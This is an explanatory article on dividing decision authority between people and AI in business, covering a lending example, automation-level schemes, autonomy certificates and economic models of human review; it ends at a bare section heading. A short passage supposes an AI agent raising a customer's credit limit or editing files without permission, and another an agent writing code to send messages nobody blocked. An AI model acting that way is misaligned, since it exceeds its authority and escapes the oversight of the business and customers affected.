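# Dividing decisions between people and AI in business to prevent harm

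## Decisions, authority and harm when a business uses AI

Businesses now use artificial intelligence (AI) in deciding whom to hire, which insurance claims to pay, what price to charge, whether to refund a customer, and whether to release a software change. At some firms the AI system only gives advice, while at others it makes the decision and sometimes carries it out. A wrong decision can hurt the applicant or customer as well as the firm. One proposal for preventing such harm is to set in advance which decisions people make and which AI makes, and then to write laws based on that division.

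Dividing decisions between people and AI assigns decision authority, the right to settle a question so that the business acts on the answer. Authority differs from ability. For example, an AI system may predict unpaid loans better than any employee without having the right to refuse a loan, and an employee who has that right may use it badly.

### A lending desk, step by step

A hypothetical lender uses an AI system to handle 1,000 personal loan applications a month. The system first gathers each applicant's credit file, bank statements and payslips, and in one case it mixes up two people who share a name and date of birth. The applicant would spot the error at once if the lender showed them the file, but an employee who sees only a summary probably would not.

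The system then scores how likely the applicant is to repay. Errors are harder to stop here, because an undeserved low score looks like a deserved one. If the scoring marks down everyone from certain postcodes, no single file will show it. An analyst who compares several hundred files might find the fault, but a loan officer who reads them one at a time is unlikely to.

Next, the system compares the score with a cut-off and recommends approval or refusal. This is the natural place for a reviewer, the person the business asks to check an AI system's output or proposed action. The reviewer can override the recommendation, which means departing from it, rightly or wrongly.

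The next step is the decision, when the lender treats the question as closed and sends the letter. If a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, the lender has a human in the loop. If the system decides by itself while a person watches and can step in, the lender has a human on the loop. When that person is ill, lending stops under the first arrangement but continues under the second.

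The last step is sending the money. A system that can do this is an AI agent, which can use tools to take actions, such as sending payments or changing files, as well as give answers. A payment to the wrong account may become impossible to recover within minutes, so a supervisor who reads the log the next morning is too late. A hard limit in the payment software that blocks any transfer above the approved sum would be more effective.

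Suppose the lender's handbook gives the final say to a loan officer. The officer then has formal authority, the official right to decide, but may not have real authority, which is effective control over the outcome. One officer reviewing all 1,000 files in twenty working days must get through 50 a day, or about nine minutes each. If the officer accepts practically every recommendation, real authority has passed to the system and to whoever set its cut-off. Economists have modelled this split between formal and real authority in ordinary firms. Outsiders can easily miss it because the officer signs the file either way.

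### The harms at stake

Wrongly refusing a loan is the harm a lender is least likely to notice. A bad approval shows up when the borrower stops paying, but the accounts don't show whether a refused applicant would have repaid, so a lending desk's record can look better than its decisions were. When wrong refusals fall more heavily on one group, the harm is discrimination. This can happen even if nobody recorded which group applicants belong to, because the system may infer it from a postcode or job history.

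A loan can cause financial loss to the lender if it is not repaid, or to the borrower if it is unaffordable. Unauthorised acts are a separate problem because they can do damage even when the decision is right. An AI agent that raises a customer's credit limit or edits a file to clear a queue without permission has exceeded its authority, even if a manager would have agreed.

Petrunenko and Hudima (2026), in *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence into the Business Processes of Economic Entities*, add two harms, the loss of privacy and the difficulty people have in getting justice after an automated decision. The second makes the other harms worse, because an applicant who cannot find out why the lender refused the loan cannot point to the mixed-up credit file, and the best check at the first step is lost. They also propose a balance, but one that consists of algorithm audits, ethical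 reviews and common standards, without a list of decisions reserved for people.

Sometimes nobody answers for a harm. The loan officer can say they followed the score, the software company can say it sold only a tool, and the lender can say it had an officer in place. Kazantsev (2025), in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm Caused by Artificial*, warns of a legal vacuum in which a group of offences has no responsible party. Kazantsev rejects the view that an AI system's errors should be treated as force majeure, an event outside anyone's control, because this would in practice abolish responsibility and invite people to commit crimes through AI.

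Keeping AI away from decisions also has drawbacks. In *Cognitive Reapportionment and the Art of Letting Go*, Konsynski, Kathuria and Karhade (2024) warn against giving AI too much autonomy, but also against giving it too little, which they say loses efficiency, productivity and safety. If the AI system makes fewer wrong refusals than the officers, a rule that lets only officers issue refusals will cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

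### Lists, levels and stages

Engineers had to decide which tasks to give people and which to give machines long before businesses used AI. In 1951 ten American psychologists planned a research programme for air traffic control. In the report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) compared the abilities of people and machines. They judged people better than the machines of the day at detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts from long ago, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule) and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and forcefully, doing routine work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Paul Fitts edited the report, and the comparison became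 known as the Fitts list. Under this list, a computer would do the arithmetic for a loan application, and a loan officer would assess a self-employed applicant with an unusual income.

The obvious objection to the list is that it stays the same while machines improve. The 1951 report acknowledged that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) granted that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers and that statistical prediction competed with human judgement. The lender would rely on those same two entries, induction and judgement, to justify keeping its officer. Fitts himself had called the attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading" in 1962.

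De Winter and Dodou defend the list anyway. They treat it as a scientific theory and find that it explains well and simply which tasks designers automate, namely those that machines do better. This may be right, but it is little help to a legislator, because a theory of what firms do automate gives no reason why any decision ought to stay with a person. If firms hand over whatever machines do better, people will keep fewer tasks as machines improve. Konsynski and colleagues still placed hiring and corporate strategy among the decisions that people typically make, but expected the line between human and machine decisions to blur.

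De Winter and Dodou report a deeper objection from the safety researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods. Handing a task to a computer can remove a human weakness, but it also creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that no designer expected. On this view, the two columns were never independent, and updating them every few years would not fix them.

A second tradition uses a scale instead of an either-or choice. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and distinguished ten levels of automation. In the wording that later became standard, the person does everything at level 1. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. At level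 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person. Only levels 1 to 5 keep a human in the loop, in the sense that the computer cannot act without the person's decision. The move to level 6 is a large change in a busy workplace, because an action goes ahead if the person does not respond in time.

A single number for the level of automation still leaves out too much. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work into four stages, each with its own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The lender might automate data gathering and scoring almost fully, hold the choice at level 4, and automate the payout. A rival might differ only in how far it automates the choice. Both firms could truthfully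 say that they "use AI in lending", but their applicants would face quite different risks. Parasuraman and colleagues also wanted designers to judge a system first by its effects on the people who work with it, including their workload, grasp of the situation, complacency and loss of skill.

The US Federal Aviation Administration included a ranking of automation levels, from high to low, in the *Automation* chapter (2003) of its human factors design standard. Many current schemes for assigning decisions to AI use similar rankings.

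### The work that automation leaves behind

All these schemes assume that people can do the tasks left to them. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that this is often false. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, usually the hard ones, and must also monitor the machine.

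Bainbridge gives several reasons why people monitor automated systems poorly. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so operators who have spent years monitoring may have lost theirs by the time an emergency occurs. The emergency is likely to require more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve the attention problem, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

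The hardest of the ironies is that the firm brought in the computer because it decides better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check its decisions. Where the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to check it. Bainbridge calls this kind of checking an "impossible task".

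Bainbridge wrote about process plants and cockpits, where the operator waits for a rare alarm and may have seconds to respond. A loan officer gets a new file every nine minutes and can set a doubtful one aside, so the half-hour limit on attention does not apply directly. But the loss of skill and the lack of a standard for judging the system's output apply fully. An officer who has not assessed an application unaided for two years has little except a feeling to check the score against. Bainbridge suggested that plant operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift. Similarly, a loan officer could decide some files each day before seeing the system's recommendation.

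The 1951 report anticipated much of this. It described four possible systems, from full automation to control by people with better displays, and doubted the one in which people only monitor. It proposed that machines should monitor people instead, with equipment that would make it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The hard limit on the lender's payments is a safeguard of the same kind, and it works whether an officer or an AI agent makes the mistake.

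*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's notion of an irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to training, procedures and design. Adding a reviewer to an AI system could well be another case, because the reviewer's presence reassures managers, who may then spend less on testing the system.

### The proposal in three steps

Kazantsev gives the fullest version of the proposal, in an article from the Chamber of Commerce and Industry of the Russian Federation. Under this proposal, scholars would first justify in theory the right balance between people and AI in business processes, and the balance would then be tested in practice. Legal rules would follow where possible and necessary, based on the results of those two steps. Kazantsev already suggests a starting point: key decisions that affect the rights and legitimate interests of people or companies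 should stay with people "wherever possible", and AI should generally supply experts with data rather than replace them.

The justification for having a human officer must still hold as machines improve. Kazantsev's does in part, because it appeals to a person's ethics and human-centred values as well as accuracy. The supporting example is weaker. In it, an algorithm that controls a reservoir floods a village because flooding is the cheaper option, but an official under orders to cut costs might do the same, and a designer can forbid the option outright. Kazantsev also leaves open which decisions are "key". Refusing a mortgage surely is one, but it is harder to say whether refusing a small overdraft or quoting one customer a higher rate than another is. If human values are the reason for having the officer, the officer needs real authority, because merely signing somebody else's conclusion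 doesn't bring those values to the decision.

Tests of human review should count the mistakes reviewers add as well as those they find. Suppose the lender's system makes a harmful error on 30 of its 1,000 applications and the officer stops 18 of them. The catch rate, the share of the AI system's harmful errors that the reviewer stops, is 60 per cent. If the officer also wrongly overrides 2 per cent of the 970 sound recommendations, that adds about 19 errors, and the desk finishes the month with 31 where the system alone would have made 30. The errors may differ in gravity, so these totals do not show whether the review increased harm overall, but the catch rate alone would have made it look like a success. A fair test would compare the officer alone, the system alone and the two together on the same kinds of file. It would also need some way to learn which refusals were wrong, perhaps by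 lending to a random sample of the people whom the desk would have turned down. Kazantsev's article is a work of legal theory and contains no such trial.

Legislation needs a rule that an inspector can check. Requiring an officer to approve each refusal is easy to verify but secures only formal authority. Requiring the officer to really decide is closer to the aim, but to enforce it an inspector would need override records, time per file and test cases with planted errors. Some lawyers ask only that AI decision-making allow for human intervention, which is the rule of thumb in the legal survey *Artificial Intelligence*. A lender with a human on the loop would meet that standard but break Kazantsev's stricter general rule that a person makes the decision.

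Kazantsev also admits that the general rule of reserving decisions for a person cannot work for some systems. A robotic taxi makes no economic sense if it needs a driver at the wheel, and much the same is true of a ship's autopilot or a robot that performs microsurgery. For these systems, the article relies on liability instead, holding the owner liable by default until someone proves another party's guilt. A lender whose business is built on promising loans within seconds of an application, at any hour, depends on the same exception.

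## Published schemes for deciding what AI may decide

Kazantsev would keep "key" decisions for people but doesn't explain how to recognise them. Other researchers and business advisers have published schemes intended to identify such decisions. Some sort decisions by how much harm a mistake would cause, or by how clearly the data determine the answer. Others start from the user's role, or from who already has the authority to decide. The same decision can go to a person under one scheme and to an AI agent under another, so a firm needs to know the reasons behind the categories.

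### Risk and ambiguity

The simplest way to divide decisions is by risk. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) proposes a "hierarchical authorization" with three tiers. AI may decide alone on low-risk routine work, such as data input and basic customer support. On moderate-risk work, such as shopping suggestions and content moderation, AI may propose decisions but a person must supervise. In high-risk uses, such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI only supports a person, who makes the final decision.

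Liu and Xu's reasons come from the idea of meaningful human control, which grew out of debates about autonomous weapons. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. The system must respond to human moral reasons, and its actions must trace back to at least one person who can understand what it does and how others might fairly react. Liu and Xu draw from this the practical rule that a human choice must actually change the outcome. If a doctor rejects an AI diagnosis, for example, the system must carry out the doctor's correction.

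Liu and Xu define the tiers less precisely than the rule. They give no sum of money or error rate above which a decision stops being low-risk. Their examples are kinds of work, but risk varies a lot within each kind. For example, a customer support agent might reset a password or cut off somebody's phone. Their chapter is conceptual and reports no test of the tiers.

*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (2026), a briefing from the MIT Center for Information Systems Research, adds a second variable, ambiguity, which is high when data don't clearly determine the answer. Routine decisions are low on both variables, and AI can handle most of the work. Strategic decisions are high on both, so people lead and AI supplies analysis. When ambiguity is high but mistakes have minor consequences, as with ideas for a marketing campaign, people and AI experiment together. For "consequential" decisions, where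 the answer is clear but a mistake would be serious, AI acts within limits while people monitor it and deal with exceptions.

In the briefing's scheme, unlike Liu and Xu's, high risk alone is not enough reason to give a decision to a person. The briefing's example is One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company that had more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. One NZ lets agents upgrade customers' plans because clear limits make this workable, and because having a human answer every question would slow the service without necessarily improving outcomes. Its leaders also set one absolute rule, that the company could never get a customer's price wrong, and used it to decide which interactions needed a human in the loop. Other firms could also start by naming the error they cannot tolerate, whether or not they accept the four types.

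The briefing is based on thirty interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. By One NZ's figures, agents cut the time to build a marketing audience by 60 per cent and resolve more than 60 per cent of questions in the customer app. The briefing gives no error rates or complaint figures. It defines high risk by "financial, operational, or reputational impact", which describes the company's losses better than the customer's.

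In *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026) judge how ambiguous a decision is partly by what the firm has written down. They consider whether the problem is routine, how bad the consequences could be, how clear the goal is and how many solutions are possible, and then whether the AI system has the relevant knowledge. In one of their two cases, a car maker has thousands of labelled examples of paint defects, so AI decides which parts to reject. When a new part arrives, AI still decides but a person checks. The other case is choosing a factory site, where AI might screen locations but is unlikely to get full control.

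Marx and colleagues want an AI system to give up authority when it lacks the knowledge to handle a case. This would help with an unfamiliar car part, but it would help less with the lender whose system merged two people's credit files, because the merged file looked complete. They also suggest handing some tasks back to people even when AI could do them, to preserve skills, much as Bainbridge did for plant operators. Their paper is a position paper, and the two cases illustrate the framework without testing it.

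### The user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, start from the user instead of the decision. They distinguish five roles, each giving the agent more autonomy:

1. An operator plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request.
2. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time.
3. A consultant gives preferences and expertise while the agent leads.
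4. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs consent for a consequential action.
5. An observer can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, but cannot otherwise intervene.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" mainly argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its ability. For example, a developer can require a very capable agent to ask before every step and let a simple one run calculations all night unsupervised. The paper suggests that the user should act as operator for high-stakes expert work and as approver for large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. If this is right, better AI does not by itself oblige a firm to give up control.

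*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale from Morris and colleagues in which the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the labels describe the user, who is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3. A contract that permits "level 3" would therefore have to name the scale.

Feng and colleagues propose enforcing the levels with autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and working environment. To get one, a developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. An outside body, such as a government agency, nonprofit or company, would then run private tests and either issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment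 could invalidate the certificate. If the lender gave its scoring agent the power to send money, the developer would have to apply again.

Such a certificate limits how independently an agent works but does not specify which decisions it may make. An agent that orders stationery and one that refuses loans could both hold a level 4 certificate. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a scheme for supply chains, also distinguishes autonomy from delegated decision authority.

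The test behind the certificates is also flawed because its result depends partly on the agent's ability, not just its autonomy. Feng and colleagues sketch an "assisted evaluation", in which the agent first attempts a task alone and a user then helps more in each round until the agent reaches a set standard. The amount of help needed determines the level. An agent that never asks for help and does the job badly would therefore get a low level or none, even though it is highly autonomous by their own definition. Feng and colleagues have not tried out the test.

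They list "rubber stamping" by approvers as an open problem. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) offers a way to detect it, on the principle that an agent whose approvals are a formality has more autonomy than the policy states. The evidence includes how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, whether the screen shows the consequences, and the quality of the reviews in a sample. Testers can also mix wrong proposals in with the ordinary ones to see whether reviewers notice, blocking the wrong ones before they do any damage.

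*Trust Before Autonomy* (2026), which concerns AI agents that analyse satellite images in crises, turns the five roles into successive levels. An agent must produce specified evidence at each level, and in an early stage of real use it loses its permission if its performance drifts. Level 5 is only for tasks with minor consequences, such as screening images for cloud.

### Authority on paper and in practice

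A firm can assign authority clearly and still find that someone else exercises it. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) illustrates this with an invented consumer goods company. The company's policy lets a country manager approve discounts of up to 10 per cent. Larger discounts need the regional director's approval, and those above 25 per cent also need the finance department's.

In practice, the sales staff still take hard cases to the previous director, who has moved to another job but knows the big customers. They often get approval by phone and enter it in the system later. The new director has never been registered in the pricing software, so it would block the only person the policy authorises. The size of a discount is also uncertain, because Sales measures it from the list price and Finance from the invoice price after standing terms. If the list price is 100 dollars,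 standing terms reduce it to 95, and a salesperson offers 88, Sales calculates a 12 per cent discount, which needs the director's approval, while Finance calculates about 7 per cent, which does not.

An AI agent set up from the software's permissions would follow the authority recorded there, without the staff's knowledge of whom to call in practice. Shariff therefore wants firms to measure the gap between documented and actual authority before they delegate anything. The measure, called the DNA-Coefficient, is zero when the two match. It would combine a comparison of official and actual approvers in past decisions, an analysis of who communicates with whom, and interviews about whom staff consult. Representatives of the business, technical and governance sides would each have to confirm a score before anyone used it.

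Shariff says that nobody has tested these instruments, although a pilot is planned. Even a perfect score would only describe the present arrangement. The coefficient does not show whether a firm should change its policy or its practice. The firm may want to change the policy if the old director makes better decisions than the new one, or the practice if the old director favours friends. Separately from the coefficient, Shariff argues that whoever sets an agent's objective and permissions gains power over its decisions, so someone independent of the technology department should audit those settings.

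### Priority for people

Litau, Sologub and Kholodov (2024) argue in *Principles of Using AI in Managing Entrepreneurial Projects* that AI looks for the most efficient answer to a particular task, while fairness, responsibility, loyalty and empathy remain human qualities. An answer that is best for the firm may therefore wrong an employee or the public. They used a matrix of management processes in eight areas, including finance, personnel and safety, to judge how likely AI was to conflict with human intelligence in each process. They concluded that AI could take priority in 8 per cent of the processes. In 66 per cent a person had to check the data or steer, and in 25 per cent the risk of conflict was so high that humanistic principles should take priority.

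These figures look more exact than they are. Litau and colleagues relied on theory and a review of several dozen business software products, and describe no scoring rule or independent raters. Each process counts once, whether it involves ten decisions a year or ten million. The scheme also allows AI priority in the planning side of personnel management, where a plan can lead to people losing their jobs. The matrix is best read as a record of three scholars' judgement of 2024 software, and they warn that information about AI goes out of date quickly.

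Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should build only semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run new code beyond limits set in advance. With less autonomous agents, developers decide which functions exist, even if the agent chooses when and how to use them. Developers can therefore block all messages to outsiders, for instance. An agent that writes its own functions may create a way to send messages that nobody thought to block.

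They reached this view by collecting claims about benefits and harms from research, industry surveys, product descriptions and news reports, and sorting them under fourteen values. Risks to privacy, safety and security grew with autonomy, while efficiency and several other values could improve or worsen. They reasoned about possible harms and didn't measure how often these occur. Their historical example is from 1980, when computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. A loan officer who has only the AI system's summary can't make that kind of check.

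Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could offset human error and irrationality, and that very general AI could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even if AI could do this. The dispute is irrelevant to most businesses. An agent that refuses loans using a fixed set of tools is not fully autonomous by Mitchell and colleagues' definition, even if no person ever looks at its decisions, so a ban on full autonomy would not cover it. Coding agents are harder to classify because their ordinary work is writing and running code. Whether they count as fully autonomous depends on how tightly the firm restricts them.

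Employees use other criteria to decide what AI may do. *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey emailed to 8,000 developers at Microsoft, with 448 usable responses. Most would let AI produce work under their oversight. Developers who felt accountable for a task were less likely to let AI act for them, and those who identified with a task were less likely to let it decide. They were more willing to let AI make decisions in mentally demanding tasks. This could be a problem for firms that let staff choose what to delegate, because errors may be hardest to spot in those tasks. The survey covered one company and measured preferences, not the quality of the resulting decisions.

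### Letting AI decide where it does better

The argument against reserving decisions for people is that doing so causes harm where an AI system would decide better. People can build human values into the system's goals and limits beforehand, so those values need not require a person at every decision. Feng and colleagues accept that when information is too complex for users to follow, involving them may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided.

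Of these schemes, the "autonomous business model" in *AI is the Strategy* (Bohnsack and de Wet, 2025) leaves the most to AI. Owners would set goals and constraints, while AI agents would run sales, operations and customer service, handle refunds, and pass complex cases to staff. The paper's examples are Swan AI, a start-up whose three founders hope to reach 30 million dollars in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone, and an imagined future version of the airline Ryanair. Neither example shows that AI makes better decisions, because the first is a goal and the second is hypothetical.

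*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more careful policy, in which a firm keeps revising its estimate of how well the AI system performs and gives it more or less authority accordingly. The system's own confidence is a poor guide to how much authority it should have, because an overconfident system would be given too much. The paper includes an empirical validation, which most of the schemes here lack.

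The policy depends on the firm knowing how its decisions turned out. A lender that cannot tell which of its refusals were wrong could give more authority to a system that makes more of these mistakes. It would also need to check results for each group of applicants, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Without such evidence, the claim that the AI system does better is a guess. If a firm has the evidence and it favours the AI system, accuracy is no longer a reason to reserve the decision for a person, and anyone who still wants a person to decide must give another reason.

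### A refund of 900 dollars

Suppose an online shop sells a laptop for 900 dollars and it arrives with a cracked screen. The shop refunds goods damaged in delivery if the customer reports the damage within 30 days. The customer sends a photograph on day 12. The shop has an AI agent that can make payments.

The tiers of Liu and Xu and the MIT matrix can both be applied to this case. A third scheme, the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), classifies the agent itself. It scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how much data the agent can reach and whether its actions are reversible. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk, so that a low average cannot hide a dangerous feature. An agent with one 3 and eleven 1s, for example, would average only about 1.2. Full authority to carry out transactions scores 3.

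| Scheme | What settles the matter | Result for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and Xu | The kind of work, here basic customer support | The agent decides alone |
| MIT CISR | A clear policy, and the cost of a mistake | The agent decides within limits that people set |
| Liu and colleagues | The agent's power to make payments | The agent is high-risk and needs the strictest controls, such as outside validation |

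The first two results could change. A manager could reasonably rate any 900-dollar payment as moderate-risk, and Liu and Xu's tiers would then require a person to supervise. Under the MIT matrix, the case would become ambiguous if the courier insisted that the customer dropped the laptop. A person should then lead if the shop is small enough for paying 900 dollars to hurt it.

By contrast, ARC gives the same result for a refund of 9 dollars as for one of 900, because the score depends on what the agent can do, not the sum at stake. Taking away the agent's power to pay might not lower the score, since harm that could reach the public also scores 3. ARC calls for strict controls but does not specify who should decide the refund. Liu and colleagues give an illustrative example of their scheme in use but present no study of whether its scores predict harm.

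None of the three schemes distinguishes between paying a claim and refusing it. Like the lender, the shop will probably notice a wrong payment but not a wrong refusal, which here would cost the customer 900 dollars. Human approval does not make a payment easier to recover, because reversibility depends on the action and not on who authorised it (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026). The shop might sensibly let the agent pay clear claims up to a limit but require a person to confirm any refusal. The limit would need to apply to each customer as well as each claim, or fraudsters would soon learn to split a large claim into smaller ones.

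### Testing a scheme

None of the schemes in the refund comparison comes with a study of whether firms that use it cause less harm, nor do the autonomy certificates, the Authority Resolution Framework or the Russian matrix. Some newer proposals include testing, but this does not validate the scheme itself. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a design requirement that agents with more autonomy pass more test scenarios at a higher pass mark, which somebody still has to choose.

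*AgentStripes* (2026), which grades the maturity of AI agents, contains a good design for a validation study that nobody has yet carried out. The study would test whether independent raters give the same agent the same level, and whether the levels predict outcomes such as how well an agent recovers when testers break its tools or how often it causes incidents. The people measuring these outcomes would not know the agents' levels.

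Testing whether raters agree should come first, because a tier cannot predict harm reliably if two managers put the same refund in different tiers. It is also easier than testing whether the tiers predict harm, since it needs no data on outcomes. The laptop shop could do it in an afternoon by giving ten managers the same fifty refund requests and comparing the tiers they choose.

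## Economic models of who should decide

Even if ten managers put a refund in the same tier, they could all be wrong about whether a person should check it. Human review costs money and adds some mistakes, so a firm needs to know whether it prevents more harm than it causes. Economists and computer scientists have built models of this trade-off, some of which also cover how a person's effort changes once an AI system does part of the work.

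### The value of one review

A short formula gives the value, V, of having a person review one AI decision:

V = e·c·H − (1 − e)·o·K − r

Here e is the AI system's error rate, c is the reviewer's catch rate and H is the harm from one error. Their product is the average harm that review prevents per case. The reviewer also wrongly overrides a share o of sound decisions, at a cost of K each, and the review itself costs r.

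In an invented example, an insurer's AI system settles household claims and makes a harmful error in 4 per cent of cases, with each error doing 2,000 dollars of harm. Reviewers wrongly override 1 per cent of the sound decisions at a cost of 300 dollars each, and each review costs 6 dollars. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, they prevent 48 dollars of harm per case on average. Subtracting 2.88 dollars for wrong overrides and 6 dollars for the review leaves a gain of about 39 dollars. At a catch rate of 14 per cent the gain is only about 2 dollars, and at 5 per cent each review loses about 5 dollars. The break-even rate is about 11 per cent. The value of a reviewer therefore depends heavily on the catch rate, and the next section covers the rates that experiments have measured.

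As the AI system improves, reviewers must catch a larger share of its errors to break even. If the insurer's system made errors in only 1 per cent of cases, reviewers would have to catch about 45 per cent of them. Below an error rate of about 0.45 per cent, even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the errors. A legal duty to review every decision would therefore become harder to justify on cost grounds as systems improved, unless the remaining errors were more serious.

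The result also depends on whose harm the firm counts. If a wrong refusal costs the customer 1,700 dollars and the insurer only 300, the insurer loses nearly 2 dollars per review at a 60 per cent catch rate. It would therefore drop the review, even though each one is worth 39 dollars to everyone together. Liability rules can change this calculation, but De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, found that making the operator of an AI system liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system.

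*The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on regulated firms, argues that AI can save money even if people check all of its output, as long as checking is much cheaper than producing the output. Copying fields from a form is one example. AI with full review does not save money in work that needs a lot of judgement, because checking a decision costs nearly as much as making it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise treats the effort of verification as what determines whether AI adds to human work or hollows it out.

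Errors can also cancel the time that AI saves. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses results from an experiment in which consultants worked on a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5 per cent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and brief training in prompting took 26.2 minutes but were right only 60 per cent of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave 24.5 more wrong answers per hundred. Using AI therefore saved time overall only if catching and undoing each extra wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes of a consultant's time, which is longer than the whole task took without AI.

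### What the formula leaves out

An average can hide rare but very large losses. If one claim in 100,000 led to a loss of 5 million dollars, that alone would add 50 dollars to the expected harm per case, yet the insurer might run the system for years without seeing such a loss. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves that even when a test finds no errors, the upper bound on risk stays above zero. After 300 error-free files, for example, a firm can be 95 per cent confident only that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. Lonkar also derives a rule, close to the formula above, for sending uncertain cases to reviewers, but would not let good average scores make up for failures in critical fields such as amounts and account numbers. The paper is theoretical and contains no trial.

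The formula also assumes that a reviewer is equally likely to catch every error. But a reviewer who relies on the same misleading document as the AI system will tend to miss the errors that the system makes. People account for this overlap poorly. Radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) treated their own information and the AI's predictions as independent, and *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models this mistake as "correlation neglect".

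Errors may also cluster in time. A faulty software update could cause hundreds of wrong settlements in one afternoon, when the reviewers are busiest. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models an AI system in which one incident makes another more likely, and a manager who can switch to a slower, more expensive arrangement with human help. In exploratory tests on two datasets, forecasts that used past incidents did better than those that ignored them. In the simulations, constant human involvement gave the best quality at the highest cost, and the switching policy fell in between. An insurer could apply the idea cheaply by reviewing more claims for a few days after each serious error.

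The formula also omits fairness and skill. It gives the same answer whether errors fall evenly on all customers or mostly on one group. It treats each case separately, although reviewers who only check may lose the skill they need for checking, as Bainbridge warned. A review that gains 39 dollars today could lose money in three years if the catch rate falls from 60 to 10 per cent.

### Formal and real authority

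The catch rate depends on how much reviewers know and how hard they try, and both depend on who has the right to decide. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gives the standard economic model of this. A boss and a subordinate must choose one of several projects, or none. At first neither knows what any project is worth, and some projects would be very bad for them. Each can put effort into finding out, and more effort raises the chance of learning what every project is worth. The subordinate's favourite project has some value for the boss, but usually less than the boss's favourite.

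A boss who has formal authority and knows the facts picks the project that benefits the boss most. If only the subordinate knows the facts, the boss approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing without the facts could be disastrous and choosing no project earns nothing. The subordinate then has real authority. Overload and urgent deadlines make this more likely because they leave the boss less time to learn the facts.

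If the boss also gives the subordinate formal authority, the subordinate works harder at finding good projects because nobody can overrule the choice, but the boss loses control over which project is chosen. A loan officer with fifty files a day resembles the overloaded boss, and the AI system resembles the subordinate. But an AI system does not put in less effort because someone can overrule it, so a lender that gave it formal authority would lose control without gaining the extra effort that is the main benefit in the model.

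The boss approves automatically on the assumption that the subordinate's proposal is always better than nothing. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the plausible projects would harm the boss, an uninformed boss can withhold approval until the subordinate provides checkable evidence that the proposed project is not the harmful one. A busy loan officer could similarly refuse to sign any rejection unless the file shows that the credit record belongs to the applicant. Checking this takes much less time than reassessing the whole application.

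In another arrangement, called "contingent delegation", the subordinate acts without approval, but the boss can stop the project later at a cost. The boss steps in only when the loss is large enough to justify that cost. This is close to human-on-the-loop oversight, and it works only for actions that someone can still reverse.

Aghion and Tirole compared their predictions with known patterns in companies. For instance, firms often let divisions decide on purchasing but keep long-term investment decisions at headquarters. They added that conclusive evidence would require more thorough studies.

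### Authority as a reason to make an effort

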